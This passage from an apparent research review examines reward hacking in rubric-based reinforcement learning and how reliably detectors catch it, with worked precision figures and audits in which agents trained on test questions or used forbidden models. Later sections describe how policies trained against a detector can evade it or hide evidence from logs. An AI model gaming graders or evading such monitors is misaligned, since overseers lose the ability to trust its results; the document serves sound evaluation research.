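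*AMARIS* (2026) reduces that risk by combining permanent anchor criteria with criteria that can change. It advises the model that revises the rubric to make minor changes or none while learning is going well and there is no sign of hacking, because drastic changes could destabilise the policy. This caution is a drawback when the signs of trouble come from the rubric itself. In Mahmoud and colleagues' run with the strong judge, the training reward and the panel's rubric score rose together. A reviser that looked only at those scores would have left the rubric alone while conciseness and relevance fell.

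*MetaRubric* (2026) clarifies ambiguous criteria without changing their core meaning, and accepts a revision only if it passes a check on held-out cases. This could help with criteria that a judge applies too loosely, but it doesn't add qualities missing from the rubric. The method also shifts weight towards groups of criteria that the policy fails more often. On Mahmoud and colleagues' medical questions, the trained policy did worst on specific assertions, which already had half the weight, so a rule like this could have made the imbalance worse.

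There is good evidence that a revised reward can work once someone has found the fault. When Luo, Xu and colleagues corrected the reward for their drawer-opening robot, most of the rise in wrong-object failures disappeared, but they already knew what to look for. Online revision has to find the fault as well as correct it, and a higher score on the revised rubric would not show that it had found the fault. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest online revision only as a next step, so their results can't show whether it would have prevented the decline they found.

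Another reply is to pair the list with a single judgement of the whole answer. Wang and Huang object that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the judge. But in their model, a single score that weighted every quality by its true importance would give each quality an index of 1 and cause no distortion, so the accuracy of the weights matters more than the number of scores.

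A holistic judge may get those weights wrong too. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges comparing whole science answers reached almost opposite verdicts. A policy trained on a holistic score could also learn to exploit the judge's bias toward long or confident answers. It is safer to use the holistic score as a reference measure. When it differs from the rubric score, the separate channels can help explain why, as the ratings for completeness and conciseness did for the medical policy.

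### An experiment that could settle the dispute

An extension of Nadaf's test could show whether revision and holistic judgement make up for an incomplete list. Researchers would start with a task that has about ten known qualities, each with a trusted reference measure. They would remove one quality from the rubric, record what each distortion index predicts, and train several policies from different random seeds. For comparison, they would train one group with the full rubric, another with a rubric that a reviser updates during training without knowing what is missing, and a third only until a holistic judge began to prefer earlier answers. They would repeat this for each of the other qualities.

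If the missing quality usually fell without revision, but the reviser or the holistic judge caught most of the loss, the case for decomposition would be much stronger. If revisers mostly refined existing criteria while the missing quality kept falling, the objection that lists leave exploitable gaps would hold in practice as well as in theory. The runs would also test how far overlap protects an unmeasured quality. That test is needed because Wang and Huang's index gives every omission the same value, so it can't predict which will suffer most. A separate comparison could test Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation by moving weight from presence to absence criteria while holding answer length constant.

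Researchers can remove only qualities they already know about, and these may be easier to rediscover than qualities nobody has thought of. The detection rate from such an experiment would therefore probably overestimate how often revision finds a real omission.

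## How reliable the diagnostics are, and what they cost

Even a complete list of channels helps only if the checks on those channels are accurate. Researchers usually report a check's recall, which is the share of cheating runs that it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest runs that it flags. An evaluator looking at a flagged run also needs to know the check's precision, which is the share of flagged runs that involved cheating.

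Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and a detector has a recall of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. It flags 45 of the 50 cheating runs and about 48 of the 950 honest ones, so more than half of the flagged runs are honest even though both error rates look low. That share falls sharply as cheating becomes more common.

| Cheating runs per 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Falsely flagged | Missed | Precision |
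|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 50 | 0 | 5% |
| 50 | 45 | 48 | 5 | 49% |
| 371 | 334 | 31 | 37 | 91% |

The lowest and highest cheating rates both come from audits of the Cybench security puzzles. Earlier audits found cheating in 0.3 per cent of logs, and Kouremetis and colleagues found it in 37.1 per cent of passes.

An evaluator who only wants to know how common cheating is can correct for these errors. If the detector flags a share $f$ of all runs, and has recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $a$, the share of cheating runs is

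$$p=\frac{f-a}{r-a}$$

In the example, $f$ is 9.25 per cent, so $p$ is (9.25 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 5 per cent. The correction doesn't identify which flagged runs are honest, so it can't help someone decide which runs to void. It also requires $r$ and $a$, which researchers can measure only on runs where they know the truth.

### Dating the start of hacking

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* creates such runs by planting a fault in the reward. In its test environment, CHERRL, one language model scores each answer against a rubric, and a second looks for a chosen feature, such as a favoured word or a sentence in which the answer praises itself. The training reward is

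$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise. The researchers record the two parts separately but hide the split from the detectors they are testing.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following and medical questions, planting one of four biases in each run. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. They date the onset of exploitation to the first step at which both the average bonus and the feature's frequency among top-scoring answers pass set thresholds. Because any threshold is arbitrary, they try twelve pairs, take the most common onset step, and report the earliest and latest as a range. The range was 4 steps wide in one run but 142 in another, where a rigid three-part layout spread slowly.

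The most accurate detector was RHDA, a language-model agent that reads the training logs. It compares early and late answers, proposes a shortcut, and searches for the step where the shortcut took hold. The table compares RHDA with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a fixed monitor that inspects three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

| Detector | Total error in steps | Error beyond the range | Runs missed | Average cost per run |
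|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA, using Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 of 6 | $0.05 |
| Claude Code, using Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 of 6 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code, using Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 of 6 | $1.56 |
| Fixed monitor | 217, over three runs | 172 | 3 of 6 | $0.003 |
| Fixed monitor that also sees the score | 300, over three runs | 255 | 3 of 6 | $0.003 |

Of RHDA's 120 steps of error, 82 come from the slow layout run, where its date still fell inside the range. The fixed monitor raised no alarm in any of the three medical runs. When the researchers repeated the test, the fixed monitor's dates had a typical spread of about 160 steps, compared with 8 for RHDA.

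RHDA can date reward hacking correctly and still misidentify its cause. Using another model, it dated the self-praise in a medical run to within one step but attributed the hacking to a formatting template. A developer who trusted that explanation would have fixed the wrong channel.

The comparison measures misses but not false alarms, because it covers only the six runs in which hacking occurred. The two runs in which the policy never found the shortcut could have tested for false alarms, as could the runs with no planted bias. Some detectors raised alarms long before hacking began. Claude Code was 302 steps early in one run using Haiku, a smaller model, and 180 steps early in another using Opus. Natural biases may also be harder to spot than the planted ones, which occurred one at a time and left visible marks in the text.

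### Counting the false alarms

*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector against audits from PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which an agent has ten hours to improve a small language model. Auditors ruled on 90 of 91 runs, deciding whether the agent had trained on test questions or used a forbidden model. The detector reads the record of each run without access to these rulings. A judge model decides by majority of three votes whether an action breaks a quoted rule, and a run with $k$ breaches scores $1/(1+k)$.

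The detector flagged 10 of the 11 runs in which the auditors had found cheating. The 95 per cent interval for its recall is wide, from 59 to almost 100 per cent, because there were so few cases. The record of the run it missed did not include the script that prepared the training data.

Shi and colleagues give no false-alarm count, but their results for each task imply one.

| Task the agent trained a model for | Runs | Flagged by the detector | Ruled cheating by auditors |
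|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software tools) | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| HealthBench | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 20 | 3 | 2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12 | 3 | 0 of 11 |
| GPQA | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| AIME | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **91** | **23** | **11 of 90** |

Besides the 10 agreed cases, the detector flagged 13 runs, one of which may be the HumanEval run without a ruling. It therefore flagged 12 or 13 of the 79 runs that the auditors cleared, a false-alarm rate of 15 or 16 per cent. Its precision was 43 or 45 per cent.

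Some of these alarms may be justified, because the detector defines hacking more broadly than the auditors did. It flags an agent for repeating one recipe with different random seeds and keeping the luckiest result, which the auditors' two questions don't cover. Someone would have to read the 13 runs to find out how many alarms are mistakes and how many result from the broader definition.

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, do report a false-alarm rate. Their stress test changes an answer and measures how far the judge's score falls. Five altered versions change the layout and keep the meaning, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers. Five others keep the layout and paraphrase the text or extract its main points. If $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ are the average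 falls in score, the test computes

$$G=\frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}+\Delta_{\text{cnt}}+\epsilon}$$

with a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero. If changing the layout costs an answer 0.24 and changing the content costs it 0.08, $G$ is 0.75. The threshold is 0.6, so the test flags the answer.

Because $G$ is a ratio, it doesn't measure how much the layout adds to the score. Falls of 0.02 and 0.01 give 0.67, which also triggers an alarm, although the layout barely affects the score. The formula fails when paraphrasing raises the score. In one of the paper's cases, falls of 0.31 and −0.12 make $G$ about 1.6, although it should stay between 0 and 1.

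The full system adds two other detectors, one that tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and people's, and one that looks for correct answers with invalid reasoning. People labelled 1,200 cases from language-model training, of which 17.1 per cent involved gaming the judge. The abstract gives a precision of 74.2 per cent and a recall of 78.6 per cent, but these match the best of eight combinations of task and judge. Another table gives the full system a precision of 71.7 per cent and a recall of 75.2 per cent, which fits the reported false-alarm rate of 6.2 per cent better. If gaming were as rare as in the opening example, that lower recall and the reported false-alarm rate would produce 38 true alarms and 59 false ones per 1,000 cases, a precision of 39 per cent.

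Akter and colleagues also tested faults that do not depend on layout. The table gives the percentage that each detector caught.

| Fault | Stress test alone | Correlation tracking alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting format | 76.4 | 48.2 | 79.1 |
| Confident false claims | 14.2 | 69.8 | 72.3 |
| Agreeing with the user | 11.7 | 67.1 | 70.8 |
| Invented citations | 18.3 | 71.4 | 74.6 |

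The stress test misses most false claims because a judge that accepts a claim in bullet points will usually accept it in a paragraph too. Correlation tracking covers these cases, but it needs human judgements, which cost more to collect.

### A rule that needs only two averages

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic that needs far fewer resources. A language model writes extra rewards to guide an agent through small puzzles, such as finding a key and opening a door. After 500 practice episodes, a rule flags possible hacking if the average reward is above 0.5 and the agent completes the task less than 20 per cent of the time. The language model then revises the reward. One faulty reward gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles, finishing only about 5 per cent of its episodes.

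The rule can flag even an agent that is learning properly. If the reward is 0.3 for picking up the key and 0.4 for opening the door, an agent that does both in 80 per cent of episodes earns an average of 0.56 from these bonuses. If it reaches the goal in only 15 per cent of episodes, the rule flags its reward, even though the agent has learned two of the three steps. The rule also fails on simulated running, where the reward is continuous and no finish line defines success. The researchers switched it off there and used the trend in the agent's returns instead.

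When they removed the rule, success on a puzzle called KeyCorridor rose from 71 to 100 per cent, and they infer that the rule had been raising false alarms there. But they did not count the alarms, and each figure is an average of only three runs. Removing a different rule lowered success from 71 to 18 per cent, even though the practice runs were too short for that rule to fire. Chance differences between runs can therefore move the average by 53 points, which is more than the 29 points they attribute to false alarms.

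Raising the reward threshold from 0.3 to 1.0 makes the rule fire less often, so it should have raised success if false alarms were causing the damage. Instead, average success on KeyCorridor fell from 74 to 48 per cent, although this difference is also within the noise.

A fixed list of common mistakes may provide most of the benefit. When the language model received only the practice results, success on KeyCorridor was 11.5 per cent. Adding the list raised it to 70.7 per cent, and adding alarms specific to the run raised it to 86.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues could not rule out that the last increase was due to chance (p = 0.34).

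### Gains and losses that come from the measurement

A diagnostic can't correct a comparison whose basic measure of success is misleading. *LocusRL* (Luan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model players of Connect Four that trained with and without an extra reward for each move. Over three training runs, the players with the extra reward won 65 of 180 games, against 75 for the others. The ten games that made up the difference all came from one training run and repeated the same sequence of moves, so the apparent effect of the reward was one software fault counted ten times. In each of those games, the player kept proposing a full column until the software substituted a legal move, which missed an immediate win.

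In seven more training runs, the effect ranged from −17.22 to +16.67 percentage points, with two positive, two negative and three at zero. The average was −0.24 points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. Results should therefore be shown for each training run as well as each channel, since an average or total can hide losses.

In another experiment from the same work, agents rewarded only for the result won 57.2 per cent of their games. Adding a reward for each move lowered this to 46.7 per cent, and reversing the sign of the added reward lowered it to 2.8 per cent. The added reward clearly affected the agents' behaviour, but it did not help them win. A diagnostic that identifies which reward channel drives a policy therefore can't establish that the channel improves performance.

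In mathematics, the program that extracts the final answer can raise the score even when the model has not improved. Suppose a model solves 40 per cent of problems both before and after training, but puts 45 per cent of its answers between the requested tags before training and all of them afterwards. If tagging is unrelated to correctness, a program that reads only tagged answers records a rise from 18 to 40 per cent, while one that correctly reads every final answer records no change. If the model's true success rate had fallen to 30 per cent, the first program would still have recorded a rise, from 18 to 30 per cent.

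A more lenient program may accept the right number anywhere in the text, including the working. Longer working can then raise the score without improving the final answer. If the same program supplies the training reward and the test score, the two will agree even when both are wrong. Evaluators can check for this by using a second extraction method and reading a sample of answers by hand. They should also keep the method of generating answers constant, because training can improve a model's typical sampled answer without improving its most probable one.

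### How many channels, and how many checks

Each added channel makes a false alarm more likely. If each channel raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest runs, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among $k$ channels is $1-0.95^k$. That is 14 per cent for three channels, 40 per cent for ten and 74 per cent for 26, the approximate number of criteria in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics. Keeping the overall rate at 5 per cent with 26 channels would require a rate of about 0.2 per cent per channel, and thresholds that strict would miss more real problems.

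People also have to read the results, and in Anderson and colleagues' 2019 user study, only eight of the 124 participants noticed the fault that the reward bars showed. A developer can store every channel and display only the few that changed most, much as Juozapaitis and colleagues select the smallest set of reasons that explains a choice. But a rare, serious failure may change its channel too little to be displayed.

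More thorough checks need more judge calls. If Mahmoud and colleagues' three panel members grade 26 criteria on each of 300 prompts, they must give 23,400 verdicts at every checkpoint. Shi and colleagues' detector needs a median of 652 calls per run. The stress test needs ten extra scores for each answer, which Akter and colleagues put at 2.1 per cent of training time, plus about 25 minutes of human checking over ten checkpoints. The self-internalisation gap needs no judge calls.

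Checking too few points in a run makes the start of hacking hard to find. In an exploratory trial in CHERRL, an agent that looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints correctly recognised a shortcut but dated its onset to step 631 instead of step 116. More checks did not always make the date more accurate, but with the smallest budgets, alarms often came only near the end of training.

One compromise is to screen every run with the detector and audit only those it flags. In the opening example, auditors would read about 93 runs instead of 1,000 and confirm 45 of the 50 cases. But to estimate the misses, they would also have to read unflagged runs, of which only 5 in about 907 involve cheating. A random sample of 100 unflagged runs would contain about half a case on average, so finding none would be weak evidence that the detector misses nothing.

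### When a diagnostic becomes part of the reward

Developers with a working diagnostic may want to penalise whatever it flags. Akter and colleagues tried this during training. They responded to alarms by cutting the scores of flagged answers by 20 per cent, switching judges at random or filtering the training data. People preferred the model's answers in 60.4 per cent of comparisons, up from 52.1 per cent. The correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores ended at 0.82, compared with 0.61 without these measures.

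When the detector is part of the reward, a policy can earn more by avoiding detection as well as by improving. Suppose that 45 of the 50 cheating runs use an obvious method and 5 use one the detector misses. If training penalises the obvious method and all 50 runs switch to the other, the only runs still flagged are the 48 or so false alarms. Cheating is as common as before, but the detector's recall has dropped from 90 per cent to zero. This is why METR warns that a fall in detected misbehaviour may reflect evasion. False alarms also do more damage when they affect the reward, because they train the policy to avoid harmless behaviour, such as using a list where one is helpful.

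The stress test seems especially vulnerable to this kind of evasion, since it catches fewer than one in five false claims or invented citations. A policy that loses points for exploiting format could regain them through confident errors, a pattern Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. Akter and colleagues report that their detector's precision fell to 65.9 per cent when attackers knew how it worked, and recovered to 78.1 per cent with additional defences. Recall matters too, because successful evasion produces misses, which lower it.

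Shi and colleagues designed their benchmark to resist gaming by crediting a written claim only if the agent took an action that tested it. They have not yet trained an agent against the scores, and they consider the method too expensive to use as a training reward. An agent might also avoid detection by keeping evidence out of the record. The one cheating run their detector missed shows that this could work, though the agent may not have left the evidence out deliberately.

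A diagnostic that isn't part of the reward still loses some independence when developers use it to choose a checkpoint or training setting, because they may select a run that happens to score well on it without being better. Choosing among a few dozen checkpoints, however, puts much less optimization pressure on the diagnostic than training on it for thousands of steps.

### What validation would justify relying on a diagnostic

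The accuracy a diagnostic needs depends on what happens after an alarm. Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged run involved cheating, $C_m$ the cost of letting a cheating run stand and $C_f$ the cost of voiding an honest one. Voiding the run is worthwhile if

$$p\,C_m>(1-p)\,C_f$$

In the opening example, $p$ is 0.49, so an evaluator should void flagged runs only if $C_m$ is at least about 6 per cent larger than $C_f$. If an alarm only prompts someone to read the run, a false alarm wastes a little time, and the same detector may be good enough.

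Before using alarms to void results or stop training, evaluators need to measure the detector's error rates on both honest and cheating runs. If a detector raises no alarm in 59 honest runs, they can be 95 per cent confident that its false-alarm rate is below 5 per cent. Measuring a recall of about 90 per cent to within 5 points takes roughly 140 cheating runs. The tests on whole runs described above had only 6 and 11 cheating runs. Akter and colleagues had about 205 gamed cases from language-model training, but these were individual comparisons, not whole training runs.

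The honest runs should include hard cases, such as a policy whose answers grow longer because the questions need more explanation. CHERRL could supply some of these if researchers set the planted bonus to zero or gave it for a feature that makes answers better.

Researchers should also fix the threshold before the test and compare the diagnostic with simpler ones. Akter and colleagues' full system scored 0.734 on F1, which combines precision and recall. It scored 0.694 without the stress test, and a detector that used only length scored 0.534. The full system still scored 0.709 when they altered answers in ways they had not used to set the threshold.

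If alarms will influence training, the validation has to include training a policy against them. Researchers would then measure how often the alarms miss, using a reference that the policy never trained on, and repeat the test with several random seeds. In CHERRL, they could add a penalty for every alarm and see whether the policy stopped collecting the planted bonus or found a way to collect it without setting off an alarm.
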